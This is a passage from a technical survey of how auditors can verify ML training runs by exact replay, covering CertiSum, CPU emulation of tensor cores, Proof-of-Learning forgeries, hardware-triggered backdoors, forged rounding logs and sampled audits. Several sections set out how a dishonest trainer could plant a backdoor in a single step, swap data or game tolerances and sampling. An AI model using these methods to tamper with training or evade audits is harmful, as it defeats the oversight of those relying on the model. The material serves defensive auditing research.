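| Qwen3-14B, 4 GPUs, tensor parallel | 4,096 | 412 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.34 |

A developer who trains in BF16 could therefore switch to CertiSum and often save time, at least with large inputs. A developer who already trains in MXFP4 would lose much of that format's speed advantage. In the first row of the table, non-exact MXFP4 takes about 56% of the BF16 time and CertiSum takes 88%, so exact summation removes nearly three quarters of the time saving. CertiSum is still far faster than Open-1B, which took 5 to 7 times as long as ordinary BF16 training.

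The advantage over BF16 can disappear with small inputs. Rhyner and colleagues attribute this to the fixed overhead of testing each matrix product and choosing a method for it, which takes up a larger share of a short step.

CertiSum's running time also depends on the values in the data. In profiled runs with data parallelism on four GPUs, its steps took 16% to 22% longer on program code than on web text, mostly because of more testing and exact computation, while BF16 times changed by less than 0.5%. If the ordinary timings for that layout increased by the same percentages, CertiSum would be roughly 3% to 18% slower than BF16 on all three models tested. The published speed advantage was measured only on web text, and there are no timings for the GB200.

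### Model quality and the hardware assumption

Nobody has shown that a model trained from scratch with CertiSum is as good as one trained in BF16. Rhyner and colleagues report training losses but no tests of the resulting models, and 200 further steps on an already trained model would reveal little about quality anyway. They cite earlier work in which MXFP4 training came close to BF16 quality with a suitable recipe. The savings in that work came from the backward pass, but CertiSum also uses MXFP4 in the forward pass and inside attention, and it leaves out some blocks of earlier words. Open-1B lost considerable quality with int8, so a long comparison would be worthwhile before a developer commits to 4-bit training to make it auditable.

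The proof of exactness also assumes that the chip adds without loss whenever FP32 can represent the result. A chip can accept MXFP4 inputs and return FP32 numbers but use a narrower adder inside. Suppose the running total is 2^23 (8,388,608) units and the next product is one unit. FP32 can represent the exact sum, 8,388,609, but an adder that keeps only 22 bits returns 8,388,608. The sum would pass CertiSum's test despite being wrong, and an honest run could fail an audit on another chip.

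Rhyner and colleagues say that developers should check this assumption for each kernel on each chip. Independent studies have not yet done so for the GB200 or the MI350X. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reproduces the arithmetic of the B200, a chip of the same generation as the GB200, for 8-, 16- and 19-bit inputs but not for 4-bit ones. When Khattak and colleagues studied AMD's matrix cores, they had no access to the MI350X's generation. The matching runs suggest that both chips meet the requirement, since a narrower adder on one of them would probably have produced a mismatch within 200 steps.

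If the assumption fails on some chip, an auditor could still avoid its floating-point adder by computing every sum with integers. This should also allow replays on GPUs that cannot multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, although such replays would be slower and nobody has reported trying one. The auditor could also write their own kernels for the matrix products, because the inputs and the rounding rule fully determine the correct result. A replay with those kernels could expose a faulty kernel in the trainer's software.

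## Hawkeye: reproducing the trainer's chip on a CPU

Hawkeye, which Badash and colleagues presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, lets an auditor imitate the trainer's GPU in software on an ordinary processor (CPU). The trainer's kernels stay unchanged, whereas the rounding log, RepOps and CertiSum all require the trainer to change how the run computes so that another chip can match it. With Hawkeye, the trainer stores no rounding log and loses no speed, but the auditor's replay is very slow.

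For example, Badash and colleagues report that the FP16 dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) comes out as 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. A faithful imitation of the L40S therefore has to lose both small products too.

### How a tensor core adds

An ordinary arithmetic unit adds two numbers at a time and rounds each sum, while a tensor core adds a group of products in one step. The tensor core multiplies exactly, shifts every product to the scale of the largest one, cuts off the bits beyond a fixed position, adds what remains as integers and converts the total to FP32.

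In the FP16 example, the leading bit of 65,504 represents 2^15. A tensor core that keeps 24 bits after the leading bit drops anything smaller than 2^−9, or about 0.00195, so both products of 0.001 become zero. If it keeps 25 bits, the cutoff is 2^−10, or about 0.00098, so each product is truncated to 0.00098 and the total prints as 0.0020.

Badash and colleagues found the first width on Ampere, the A100's generation, and the second on Hopper, the H100's, so their own model gives 0 for the A100. They also found that Ada Lovelace, the L40S's generation, adds the same way as Ampere, and Khattak and Mikaitis independently found that the L40S and the A100 behave identically in FP16 and BF16. The published example probably names the wrong GPU, since an H100 should return 0.0020. Alternatively, the A100 result may have come from a kernel that added the products in a different order.

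### Finding the order of addition

NVIDIA doesn't document which products a tensor core adds together, so Badash and colleagues work it out from the results. Their test kernels multiply two 16 by 16 matrices and add an accumulator, the running total from earlier steps, so each output is a sum of 17 terms.

The test gives some of these terms large values, around 2^20, that add up to zero. It sets every other term to 2^−20. Any small term that the chip adds in the same step as a large one disappears. The test then runs again with zeros in place of the large values. If the two totals match, the large values cancelled before the chip added any other term to them, so the chip must add that group separately. Badash and colleagues call such a group computationally neutral and try every possible group.

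The next table works out three cases from the models they recovered. Totals are in units of 2^−20.

| Terms with large values | Total on Ampere | Total on Hopper | Total with zeros instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products 1 and 2 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Accumulator and products 1 to 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Products 9 to 16 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On Ampere, the large values in the first row wipe out the accumulator and products 3 to 8, but not products 9 to 16. In the second row, the totals match. Ampere therefore adds the accumulator and the first eight products in one step, then adds the other eight products to the result in a second step. Hopper adds all 17 terms in a single step, so any large pair wipes out everything else.

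The published pseudocode gives all the large values the same size and makes half of them negative. This cannot work for Ampere's neutral group, which has nine members, so the actual test must have used at least one value of a different size.

### Width, rounding and normalization

To find the width, the test adds 1, −1 and a small power of two, and repeats this with smaller powers until the sum is 0. The smallest power that Ampere keeps is 2^−24.

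The same setup shows that the chip rounds by cutting off the extra bits. A term of 0.75 × 2^−24 gives 0, although rounding to nearest would give 2^−24. A term of −0.5 × 2^−24 also gives 0, which rules out rounding downwards. The chip also cuts off the extra bits when it converts the total to FP32. Adding 3 to 37,748,736 leaves the number unchanged, even though 37,748,740 is the nearest FP32 number to the exact sum.

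Another test checks whether the chip normalizes each product, which means rewriting it with a single 1 before the binary point. The product 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, or 1.125 × 2 in normalized form. Badash and colleagues add 2.25, −2.25 and 2^−24. Normalizing 2.25 would move the point where the chip cuts off low bits up by one bit, and the 2^−24 would be lost. It stays in the result, so Ampere doesn't normalize products before adding them.

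An emulator therefore has to use the factors as well as their product. Khattak and Mikaitis show this on the older V100 by adding 2.25 and two terms of 2^−23. The chip includes the small terms in the sum when 2.25 comes from 1.5 × 1.5, but discards them when it comes from 1 × 2.25.

Subnormal inputs have a similar effect. The FP16 number 2^−18 is subnormal, and multiplying it by 2^14 gives 2^−4. But the tensor core aligns this product as if it were about 1, so it discards small terms that it would keep next to a normalized 2^−4.

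BF16's wider range required two more tests. Within a step, a sum can exceed the largest FP32 number and come back into range without harm, but it becomes infinity if it is still too large when the step ends. For very small products, the chip stops lowering the cut at a fixed exponent, −132 on Ampere and −133 on Hopper.

### How complete the models are

Badash and colleagues compared their simulators with the GPUs on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices, and every bit matched. The tests covered FP16, BF16 and FP8, though not every format on every GPU generation. In their introduction, they also claim a 100% match on multiplications of 4096 by 4096 matrices, but their results section gives only running times for that size.

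A 4096 by 4096 multiplication would be a much stricter test. The small multiplications produced 25.6 million outputs. The larger one has 16.8 million, but each passes through 256 tensor-core multiplications, so it involves 4.3 billion intermediate results. If 25.6 million random cases show no error, the 95% upper confidence limit is still about 500 errors in 4.3 billion.

Random inputs can also miss rules that apply only to unusual values. Khattak and Mikaitis compare their models with real GPUs on up to 10 million random inputs, study any mismatch, correct the model and repeat. They argue that targeted tests find only the features someone thought to look for. But their random tests missed the limit at −132, which they discovered only after a user reported a mismatch. An auditor should therefore investigate an isolated mismatch before accusing the trainer, because a gap in the emulator could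 have caused it.

Knowing which chip the trainer used may not be enough to reproduce its FP8 arithmetic, because different instructions on an H100 handle FP8 numbers differently. One converts them to FP16 and uses the FP16 tensor core. Another uses the FP8 hardware directly and keeps only 13 bits after the leading one. If a kernel uses the second instruction to add 1 and 31 products, each equal to 2^−14, in one step, it gets exactly 1. The FP8 hardware of the newer B200 keeps 25 bits and returns about 1.0019. Badash and colleagues describe testing only the first kind of instruction, so their FP8 simulator may not cover the faster kernels that developers would use on an H100.

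### What the auditor pays

On an Apple M4 Pro processor, Hawkeye took between 41 seconds (FP8 on Hopper) and 53 seconds (BF16 on Ampere) to emulate one 4096 by 4096 multiplication. An A100 at its BF16 peak would finish the same 137 billion operations in 0.44 milliseconds, about 120,000 times as fast as the BF16 emulation. An auditor who replayed one in every 120,000 training steps on one M4 Pro would therefore need about as long as a single A100 at peak speed would need for the whole run.

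Badash and colleagues call their implementation a baseline. They argue that an auditor can tolerate a slow CPU because one reproduction is enough. They also suggest a GPU version that uses integer arithmetic, but have not built it.

Cankaya, who wrote an emulator for inference, is more optimistic. He assumes that a large server processor could sustain 16 trillion operations per second and that emulation would reduce that speed by a factor of at least ten. That leaves at most 1.6 trillion, about 600 times Hawkeye's measured speed. The table compares the two speeds, counting only matrix multiplication.

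| Work to replay | Operations | Hawkeye on an M4 Pro | Cankaya's assumed server speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 step of 512 tokens | 3.6 × 10^11 | 2 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| A step the size of Open-1B's | 5 × 10^16 | 7 months | 9 hours |
| An 8-billion-parameter model, 4 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^17 | 2.3 years | 33 hours |

Hawkeye is currently fast enough for an auditor to replay small fine-tuning jobs, but not even one step of a large pretraining run. A few servers could replay individual steps of such a run at the assumed speed, but nobody has demonstrated an emulator that fast.

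The auditor could also emulate only parts of a step. If the trainer reran a challenged step and recorded the inputs and outputs of each operation, the auditor could check a sample of individual outputs. Even at Hawkeye's speed, emulating an output that sums 4,096 products takes about three microseconds. This would make the method less simple, because the trainer would have to cooperate after the run.

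Renting the trainer's model of GPU is far cheaper than emulating it, so emulation makes most sense when the auditor cannot obtain that GPU or does not want to rely on it. Leaving the extra computation to the auditor also makes sense only if audits are rare, because RepOps slows every training step even if no one audits it, while an emulator adds work only when someone runs it.

### Inside NVIDIA's closed library

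Badash and colleagues tested Hawkeye on kernels they wrote themselves, so they knew how each large multiplication was put together. Most training runs use cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library, and NVIDIA doesn't fully document how the library splits long sums. An emulator also has to match the resulting order of additions, because the size of the running total affects where the tensor core truncates.

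*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* recovers the order of addition with a method similar to the neutral-group test. The method places a small value r at the start of a sum, moves an adjacent pair L and −L along it, and sets all other terms to zero. The value r is lost if L is added to the partial sum that contains r, but remains if L and −L cancel in a different partial sum.

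In one sum of 576 products, r disappeared when the pair started at any position from 1 to 191, and reappeared when it started at 192. It disappeared again at 383, where L and −L fell into different partial sums. The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192.

The order depends on the shape of the matrices, and there are too many shapes to test individually. But cuBLAS chooses from a finite set of methods, so one table per GPU generation and library version is enough. Kernels built from these tables matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random FP16 shapes on a GB300. Tests on the GB200 and H100 gave similar results.

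The other 60 shapes exposed a bug in cuBLAS. In one sum of 8,648 products, the library assigns 960 products to each of nine groups of threads and leaves out the last eight. An auditor who imitates the trainer's software has to leave them out as well, or an honest run will fail the audit. The exact conditions for the bug are known, so an emulator can reproduce it. Ordinary matrix multiplication in PyTorch doesn't use the faulty method, so the bug shouldn't affect most training runs.

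These reconstructed kernels run on a GPU, so the tensor core supplies its own rounding. The work's assumption that a tensor core adds its products exactly and rounds once conflicts with the truncation that Badash and colleagues and Khattak and Mikaitis measured. The tests could not reveal this conflict because the original and reconstructed kernels ran on the same hardware. An auditor with a CPU would have to combine the order of additions from this work with a tensor-core model from one of the other papers.

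The same work also avoids the need for reconstruction by modifying the compiler of Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, so that sums within a kernel always follow a balanced tree. On a GB300 and an H100, 19 of 27 kernels came within 10% of the speed they reached when the order of addition was unrestricted. However, the trainer has to use different kernels, which shifts part of the burden back to them.

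It also includes a program that checks whether two compiled kernels will return the same bits, without running them. The program reads the assembly code, reconstructs the tree of additions for each output and compares the trees. In tests on 51,152 kernel configurations on a GB300, it never classed two kernels as equivalent when their results differed. However, it often classes equivalent kernels as different. For one attention kernel, it sorted the configurations into 2,655 groups when there were only 266 distinct behaviours.

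A trainer could use such a checker to find out whether a new kernel version is safe to install during an auditable run. But the checker analyzes intermediate assembly code, and NVIDIA's assembler can change the order of operations when it translates that code into machine code.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

Cankaya's emulator comes closest to covering a complete model. It reproduces the forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 blocks, entirely on a CPU. Cankaya queries cuBLAS once on each type of GPU and catalogues which kernel it uses for each matrix shape.

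The emulator also has to imitate details of the surrounding software. It converts values to BF16 wherever the GPU writes them to memory, multiplies by a reciprocal where the compiler has replaced a division, and uses a fused multiply-add where the compiler has merged two operations from separate functions. In tests of the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that follows attention, the emulator's output matched that of an A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit. In a test of attention on 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values matched.

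To imitate the GPU's special units for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, Cankaya ran every possible input through some of their instructions and stored the results, which takes 4 GB for the exponential alone. Xie and Su (2026), in *SFU-Sim*, replace such tables with the calculation that the hardware appears to perform. The unit divides the input range into segments and evaluates a quadratic formula in each:

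C_0 + C_1 x + C_2 x²

where x is the position within the segment and the three coefficients come from a small table. For sines and cosines, Xie and Su found 64 segments per quarter turn and recovered the coefficients from the rounded outputs.

An FP32 function of one input has only 4.3 billion possible inputs, so Xie and Su could test all of them. Their model matched the hardware on every input on an Ampere, an Ada Lovelace and a Blackwell GPU. They did not test a Hopper GPU. Testing every input gives much stronger evidence than random sampling can give for tensor cores, where a 16-term FP8 dot product has about 10^77 possible inputs, according to Khattak and Mikaitis.

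### What remains unsolved in training

All of Cankaya's tests cover inference. In training, some versions of FlashAttention-3's backward pass on Hopper use atomic additions for the gradients of queries, keys and values. No emulator can predict the result, because even the trainer's own GPU might not repeat it. The claim that the trainer changes nothing therefore holds only if the trainer already uses deterministic kernels.

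The auditor needs to know more than the GPU's name, which is the only requirement Badash and colleagues give. The trainer would also have to record the other conditions that Cankaya found to affect the bits, such as software versions and batch size, but this takes almost no time or space.

Attention requires particular care. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes attention's order of operations in theory but doesn't reconstruct a closed kernel. When a model can look only at earlier words, the result depends on both how many queries the kernel handles at once and how it divides the keys. Cankaya reproduced the forward pass of one open-source version, FlashAttention-2. Each new version, and each backward pass, would need similar work.

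None of these emulators covers communication between GPUs. To replay a distributed run, the auditor would have to know the order in which the communication library summed the gradients. A trainer could instead fix that order, as Gensyn did for Open-1B, and keep its fast matrix kernels. This would slow training much less than adopting RepOps throughout, because communication took up little of Open-1B's running time even with the slower fixed-order exchange.

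Support for other manufacturers' chips is less advanced. Khattak and colleagues have modelled the matrix cores of three generations of AMD GPUs, from the MI100 to the MI300X. An auditor would still need models of AMD's special functions and of the summation order in its rocBLAS library. None of the works above models Google's TPUs. New chips also bring new instructions, and Khattak and Mikaitis's method still requires an expert to interpret mismatches and revise the model by hand. A trainer who uses the latest hardware may therefore have to wait before anyone can audit the run by emulation.

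## What tampering a replay on different hardware can detect

Exact matching is expensive, so an auditor might prefer to accept small differences between the trainer's weights and its own. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed an audit of this kind. The trainer saves its weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples used and a fingerprint of those examples. The auditor loads the saved weights W_t, repeats the next k steps and gets W'_(t+k). It accepts the trainer's W_(t+k) if

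distance between W_(t+k) and W'_(t+k) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ must be larger than the rounding differences between honest machines but far smaller than d_ref, the distance between two complete runs that differ in their random numbers. To save time, the auditor replays only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain unusually large ones.

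Such records were also meant to settle ownership disputes. A thief who has only the finished weights should need at least as much computation to forge a record as the owner needed to train the model.

### How a tolerance shelters a forger

Forging a record turned out to take much less computation than training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, altered training examples until the replay produced weights close enough to the ones they wanted. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack needs widely spaced checkpoints and a large tolerance. On one image task, it had worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10% of d_ref, but it failed when they reduced these to 10 steps and 1%.

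Fang and colleagues then found forgeries that do not depend on such settings. In one, every recorded weight change is much smaller than δ. The auditor's replay also produces a tiny change, so the two results lie within δ of each other even if the changes point in unrelated directions. The record passes although it contains no real training, and forging each update takes less computation than one forward pass of the network. In tests on two image classifiers, this forgery passed with a tolerance of 0.8% of d_ref, even when the auditor replayed every update.

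A forger can also exploit how the auditor chooses what to replay. If the forger knows that the auditor will check the five largest changes in each pass, it can make those five genuine and invent the rest.

A trainer who does most of the training honestly can also misuse the tolerance, because permitted errors carry over from one check to the next. If each check allows a deviation of 0.8% of d_ref, 125 deviations in the same direction could add up to d_ref, the distance between two independently trained models. Fang and colleagues studied runs of about 78,000 steps, or 780 intervals of 100 steps. Honest rounding differences partly cancel over that many intervals, but a dishonest trainer can choose deviations that accumulate.

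A tighter tolerance can catch more tampering. Fang and colleagues made δ proportional to the size of the weight change under test, which stopped all the attacks they knew of. They could not prove that it would stop others, because nobody can predict precisely how rounding noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. *TAO* used measured errors to set tight limits for single operations. For language models, the errors on four types of GPU were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case. Even when loosened threefold, the limits stopped every simulated attack and rejected no honest results.

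### Swapping the data behind a record

A tolerance also leaves room for doubt about which data the trainer used. In ordinary gradient descent, each update uses the average gradient of a batch of b examples. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ², the averages of two independent batches typically differ by about

σ × √(2/b).

Multiplying this by the step size gives the difference between the weights after one step. If that difference is below δ, the trainer can claim to have used a different batch and the replay will still pass. Quadrupling the batch size halves the difference, so large batches make this deception easier.

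*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines when a trainer can substitute one dataset for another in a training log. The trainer could use this substitution to deny having trained on a particular person's data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses a forger who replaces either one example wherever it occurs or the whole batch, while keeping the average gradient nearly the same.

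Requiring identical bits removes this freedom almost entirely, because the substitute batch would have to give every weight exactly the same value.

### Attacks that use the differences between GPUs

An attacker can also use rounding differences as a trigger. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a chosen image got different labels on two different GPUs. The altered model is almost undecided between the two labels for that image, so a difference in the last bits determines which one it gives. The attack succeeded in at least about 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of GPUs, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

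The attack failed completely for one pair of GPUs, an A100 and a virtualized A100, with ResNet-18, because the two returned identical bits and there was no difference to exploit. Bitwise reproducible inference would therefore remove the trigger for all GPUs that it covers.

Möller and colleagues attacked finished models, not training runs, but their results also matter for auditing training. They deliberately kept the changes to the weights small, so a comparison within a tolerance might accept them. An exact replay would expose the changes, because the declared recipe does not produce the altered weights.

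If the trainer alters the weights after the last checkpoint, every published hash can be correct while the client receives a different model. The client should therefore hash the delivered file so that the auditor can compare that hash with the replay's. If the trainer converted the weights to a smaller format before delivery, the replay has to include the conversion.

Further training was the most effective defence. After a single step on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked. Changing the batch size was unreliable, and running FP32 models in mixed precision left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. The extra training step changes the weights, so a client who applies it should record it too if anyone is to audit the final model.

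### What a bitwise match proves

Suppose the auditor replays every step and gets the trainer's final hash. Then, provided that the auditor's own machine and software computed correctly,

final weights = F(code, settings, data, seed, starting weights),

where F stands for running the declared program. The match proves that these weights follow from these inputs. It says nothing about whether the inputs were good ones.

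A matching replay also does not strictly prove what happened in the trainer's data centre. With exact summation, for example, changing the order of examples within a batch may not change any bits, and an example with a gradient of exactly zero leaves no trace. This doesn't matter to a client who cares only about the model, but it could matter to someone who wants to know which data the trainer processed.

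The table applies the match to several kinds of tampering.

| Tampering | Does a full exact replay expose it? | Further check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on undisclosed data | Yes, if the data changed any bit | None |
| Skipping steps | Yes | None |
| Editing the weights | Yes | Hash of the delivered file |
| Poison inside the declared data | No | Inspection of the data |
| Backdoor in the starting weights | No | Audit of the earlier run |
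| Seed or data order chosen for its effect | No | Public random choice |

Undisclosed data is easy to detect because even one extra text changes the weights far more than rounding does. In most of Open-1B's steps, a single text window contributes about 1/1,152 of the average gradient. Replacing that window would change bits throughout the model, so the auditor, who has only the declared data, would get a different hash.

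A replay also detects skipped steps, for a similar reason. A trainer who stops early has to publish hashes for steps it never ran. The auditor's replay will produce the real states for those steps, and their hashes won't match the invented ones.

A replay can't detect poison in the declared data, because the auditor trains on the same data. Publishing the data lets others search it for poison, but nobody can read 400 billion tokens, and a poisoned text may look ordinary.

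Starting weights cause the same problem when a client pays for the fine-tuning of an existing model. If that model has a backdoor, an honest replay reproduces whatever remains of it. Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust, in which the starting model needs its own training record, and so on back to a random start. They test statistically whether each layer's values in that random start fit the declared distribution. The test ignores where each value sits in the layer, so random values that someone has rearranged would also pass. With exact replay, an auditor can regenerate the starting weights from the seed, as is possible for Open-1B.

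### A seed chosen for its effect

A trainer can also follow the declared recipe and still influence the outcome by choosing the seed. If one run in 1,000 happens to have a property the trainer wants, trying 1,000 seeds gives a 63% chance of finding at least one such run. The trainer then publishes only that run, and every step replays correctly. Repeating a pretraining run that many times would cost too much, but a short fine-tuning job might take only minutes.

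A trainer that chooses the data order directly has more control, because it can pick each batch in response to the current weights. Möller and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Shumailov and others that manipulates training by changing only the order of the data. If the declared recipe is just a list of batches, the replay will confirm that the trainer followed the list, even if the trainer chose the order to manipulate the model.

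Open-1B limits this freedom because the seed and the list of data files determine the whole order. But the trainer still chooses the seed and the names of the data sources. The shuffle depends on those names, so renaming a source gives a new order.

A public random draw can solve this problem if the trainer first publishes a hash of the code, settings, data and file names, and the seed then comes from a source that no party controls, such as a public lottery. The client should also require the trainer to report every run it starts. Otherwise, the trainer could abandon runs with unwelcome results and draw again.

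*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses publicly verifiable randomness in this way to prevent forged batches. With 50,000 examples and batches of 64, a trainer who can choose any batch has about 10^211 options. If public randomness divides the data into batches, each pass has only 782 batches.

### What a dishonest rounding log can do

The auditor follows the rounding directions in the trainer's log, which gives the trainer another choice. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows in advance which GPU the auditor will use. If n of the auditor's results lie close to a rounding midpoint, the trainer can choose the rounding direction for each and so select from 2^n models.

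They give two reasons why this should do little harm. First, n is small, since the auditor makes only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Second, the resulting models should be similar, since using a different GPU moved the weights by only 1.1 on average, compared with 133.2 for a different data order. A client who would accept any random data order should therefore have little reason to reject a model that differs only in its rounding.

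However, a whole run involves many more choices. The next table shows the average number of corrections per step multiplied by the number of steps.

| | Corrections per step | Steps | n for the whole run | Selectable models, 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 78,125 | 1.95 million | about 10^588,000 |
| GPT-2 | 21 | about 2,150 | 45,000 | about 10^13,600 |

No trainer could try every combination of rounding choices, but it could compare a few options at each step and continue with the most promising one. The main limit on this attack is that each choice changes only the last bits of a value. Any effect on the model's behaviour appears much later, if at all, and the trainer would have to continue training from each option to find out what it is.

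The distance comparison is weaker evidence. In the models' outputs, GPU differences came to 0.26 and data-order differences to 5.3, a ratio of 5% instead of 0.8%. These figures also describe accidental differences, while a dishonest trainer would choose its deviations. And the backdoors of Möller and colleagues show that models with similar weights can still behave differently on some inputs.

### The missing check at the midpoint

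A larger problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that the published correction rule doesn't check whether the auditor's own value lies near a midpoint. The paper's security argument depends on the auditor copying the trainer's direction only in that case. Under the published rule, if the auditor has rounded up and the log entry is "down", the auditor takes the grid point below, even if its value is far from a midpoint.

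Suppose the auditor computes 2.2999 and rounds it to a grid with one decimal place. The value is far from the midpoint 2.25, so no chip would round it to 2.2 in an honest run. But if the log entry is "down", the auditor changes 2.3 to 2.2. A trainer who wanted 2.2 can therefore use it in its own run, write "down" in the log and pass the audit. With 2.3001, it could write "up" and get 2.4. Under the published rule, the trainer can choose between the two neighbouring grid points for every value that is not already on the grid.

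The number of choices is then close to the number of logged values, which is 92 million per step for GPT-2. The trainer can also make the rounding errors add up. Suppose the next layer adds 4,096 rounded values with equal weights. If the trainer rounds honestly, the errors are randomly positive or negative and typically total about 18 grid spacings. If the trainer always rounds up, the errors average half a spacing each and total about 2,048 spacings.

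In FP32 the total error is still tiny, about 0.00024 if the values lie between 1 and 2 in size. With rounding to BF16, however, the same 2,048 spacings add up to 16, while a sum of 4,096 such values with random signs is typically about 100. A trainer who falsified the log could then change a chosen result considerably. Nobody seems to have tested whether a trainer could use this to plant a particular behaviour.

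A simple check would close most of the gap. Let d be the largest difference that the two chips can produce on the same input. The auditor should follow a correction only if

distance from its own value to the midpoint ≤ d.

This never blocks a correction that an honest run needs, because in those cases the midpoint lies between the two chips' results. In the example, 2.2999 is 0.0499 from the midpoint, so with d = 0.0002 the auditor would keep 2.3 and report a suspicious entry.

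How much freedom the trainer still has depends on d. If e is the grid spacing, a share 2d/e of all values lies close enough to a midpoint for the trainer to choose the rounding direction. The table uses the mean divergence estimated earlier for GPT-2.

| The auditor follows the log for | Values the trainer can choose, per GPT-2 step |
|---|---|
| Any value, as in the published rule | 92 million |
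| Values within e/4 of a midpoint | 46 million |
| Values within 1,000 mean divergences of a midpoint | 42,000 |

The only bound that Srivastava and colleagues assume for all layers, a quarter of an FP32 spacing, would remove just half of the choices. A useful check needs a much tighter bound, but one that is too tight could make an untampered run fail.

The auditor can also count its corrections, since Srivastava and colleagues mention an unusually high number as a sign of an attack. An honest GPT-2 step needs about 21, so a trainer who used even 1% of the 42,000 remaining choices would stand out. A few extra corrections per step could still go unnoticed because the honest number varies between steps and between pairs of GPUs.

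The trainer should also have to hash the log at each checkpoint. The published scheme's hash tree covers only the weights, so a trainer could rewrite the log after learning which GPU the auditor will use. Srivastava and colleagues have released their code, and anyone planning to rely on it should first find out whether its correction function checks the distance to the midpoint.

### The odds of a sampled audit

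A full replay costs about as much as the training itself, so auditors of large runs may check only a sample. Suppose the trainer altered m of T steps and the auditor checks s steps, chosen at random. The chance of checking at least one altered step is

P = 1 − C(T − m, s) / C(T, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/T)^s,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Sampling works well against a trainer who skips steps to save money, because the trainer has to skip many steps to save much. If the trainer skips 10% of them, checking 29 steps at random gives a 95% chance of detecting it, however long the run is.

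A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one step. The trainer changes the weights at that step, publishes the hash of the changed state and continues honestly. All later steps replay correctly from the changed weights, so only a check of the altered step reveals the fraud. With m = 1, the formula reduces to P = s/T.

Open-1B has 80,957 steps, so checking one step at random has a 0.0012% chance of finding a single altered step. Auditors must start from a published checkpoint anyway, so they can improve their chances by replaying the whole interval to the next one. The table gives the chance of detection for the run's 810 intervals.

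| Intervals with an altered step | 10 intervals checked | 50 checked | 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 25% |
| 10 | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| 100 | 73% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered step, auditors would need to replay 770 of the 810 intervals, which would take one H100 about 2.3 years, almost as long as a full replay.

One step also has enough room for an attack. Donaghy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and others as evidence that a few data points can plant a backdoor. Most of Open-1B's steps process 1,152 windows of text, so a trainer could fit several hundred poisoned documents into one undeclared batch. A backdoor learned in one step might not survive the rest of the run, so an attacker would probably choose a late step or edit the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data.

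This gives auditors a reason to replay the last intervals in every audit and choose the others at random. They can also measure the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which would reveal a crude replacement of the weights without a replay. Auditors should not rely on these two precautions alone, because Fang and colleagues showed that a forger can easily work around a predictable choice. The trainer has to publish its hashes before the auditors choose, so that it cannot confine its changes to intervals they will skip.

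Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will together cover the whole run. If 810 volunteers each pick an interval at random, they will cover only about 63% of the run, because many will pick the same ones. Covering all of it with random picks would take about 5,900 volunteers on average. A public list of unclaimed intervals would reduce this to 810, but a single false report could then hide an altered step. Assigning each interval to several unrelated auditors would be safer, because only one of them has to be honest, and anyone can repeat a mismatch that auditor reports.

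### Different chips and shared software

A replay on different hardware can also expose tampering that the trainer doesn't know about, for example in a driver or a compiler. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar problem in software development. A corrupted compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, without the backdoor appearing in their source code.

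In 2005, David Wheeler published an answer called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a developer distributes a compiler as both source code and a finished program. A checker compiles the source code with an unrelated compiler, producing a second version that should behave like the developer's program, although its machine code differs. The checker then uses this second version to compile the same source code again. If everything is deterministic and nobody has tampered with the developer's program, the result should match it bit for bit. A hidden backdoor would escape detection only if the unrelated compiler contained a matching one.

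Replaying a training run works on the same principle. The recipe corresponds to the source code, the trained weights to the finished program, and the auditor's machine to the unrelated compiler. If a corrupted kernel on the trainer's GPU changes the gradients, an auditor with a different chip and different kernels will get different weights. The comparison can detect less tampering when the two systems share more components, and the schemes differ greatly in how much the systems share.

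| Scheme | What can differ between trainer and auditor | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels on one GPU type | The individual machine | GPU design, kernels, framework |
| Rounding log | GPU type, kernels | Framework, rounding code |
| RepOps | Manufacturer, compiled code | The RepOps library |
| CertiSum | Manufacturer, kernels | Rounding rules, lookup tables |
| Emulation on a CPU | Processor, all the arithmetic code | The model of the trainer's chip |

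CertiSum allows the most independence for matrix products, because auditors can write their own kernels. With RepOps, a replay on a different chip could expose a corrupted driver or a faulty GPU, but an error in the closed library would affect both the original run and the replay.

An emulator may copy faults in the trainer's type of chip and software, such as the cuBLAS bug that drops products from some sums, because the auditor builds it by observing them. If someone had planted such a bug deliberately, the replay would still match. Auditors should therefore compare the emulator with the mathematical definition as well as with the chip, and ask for an explanation of any difference too large to be explained by rounding.

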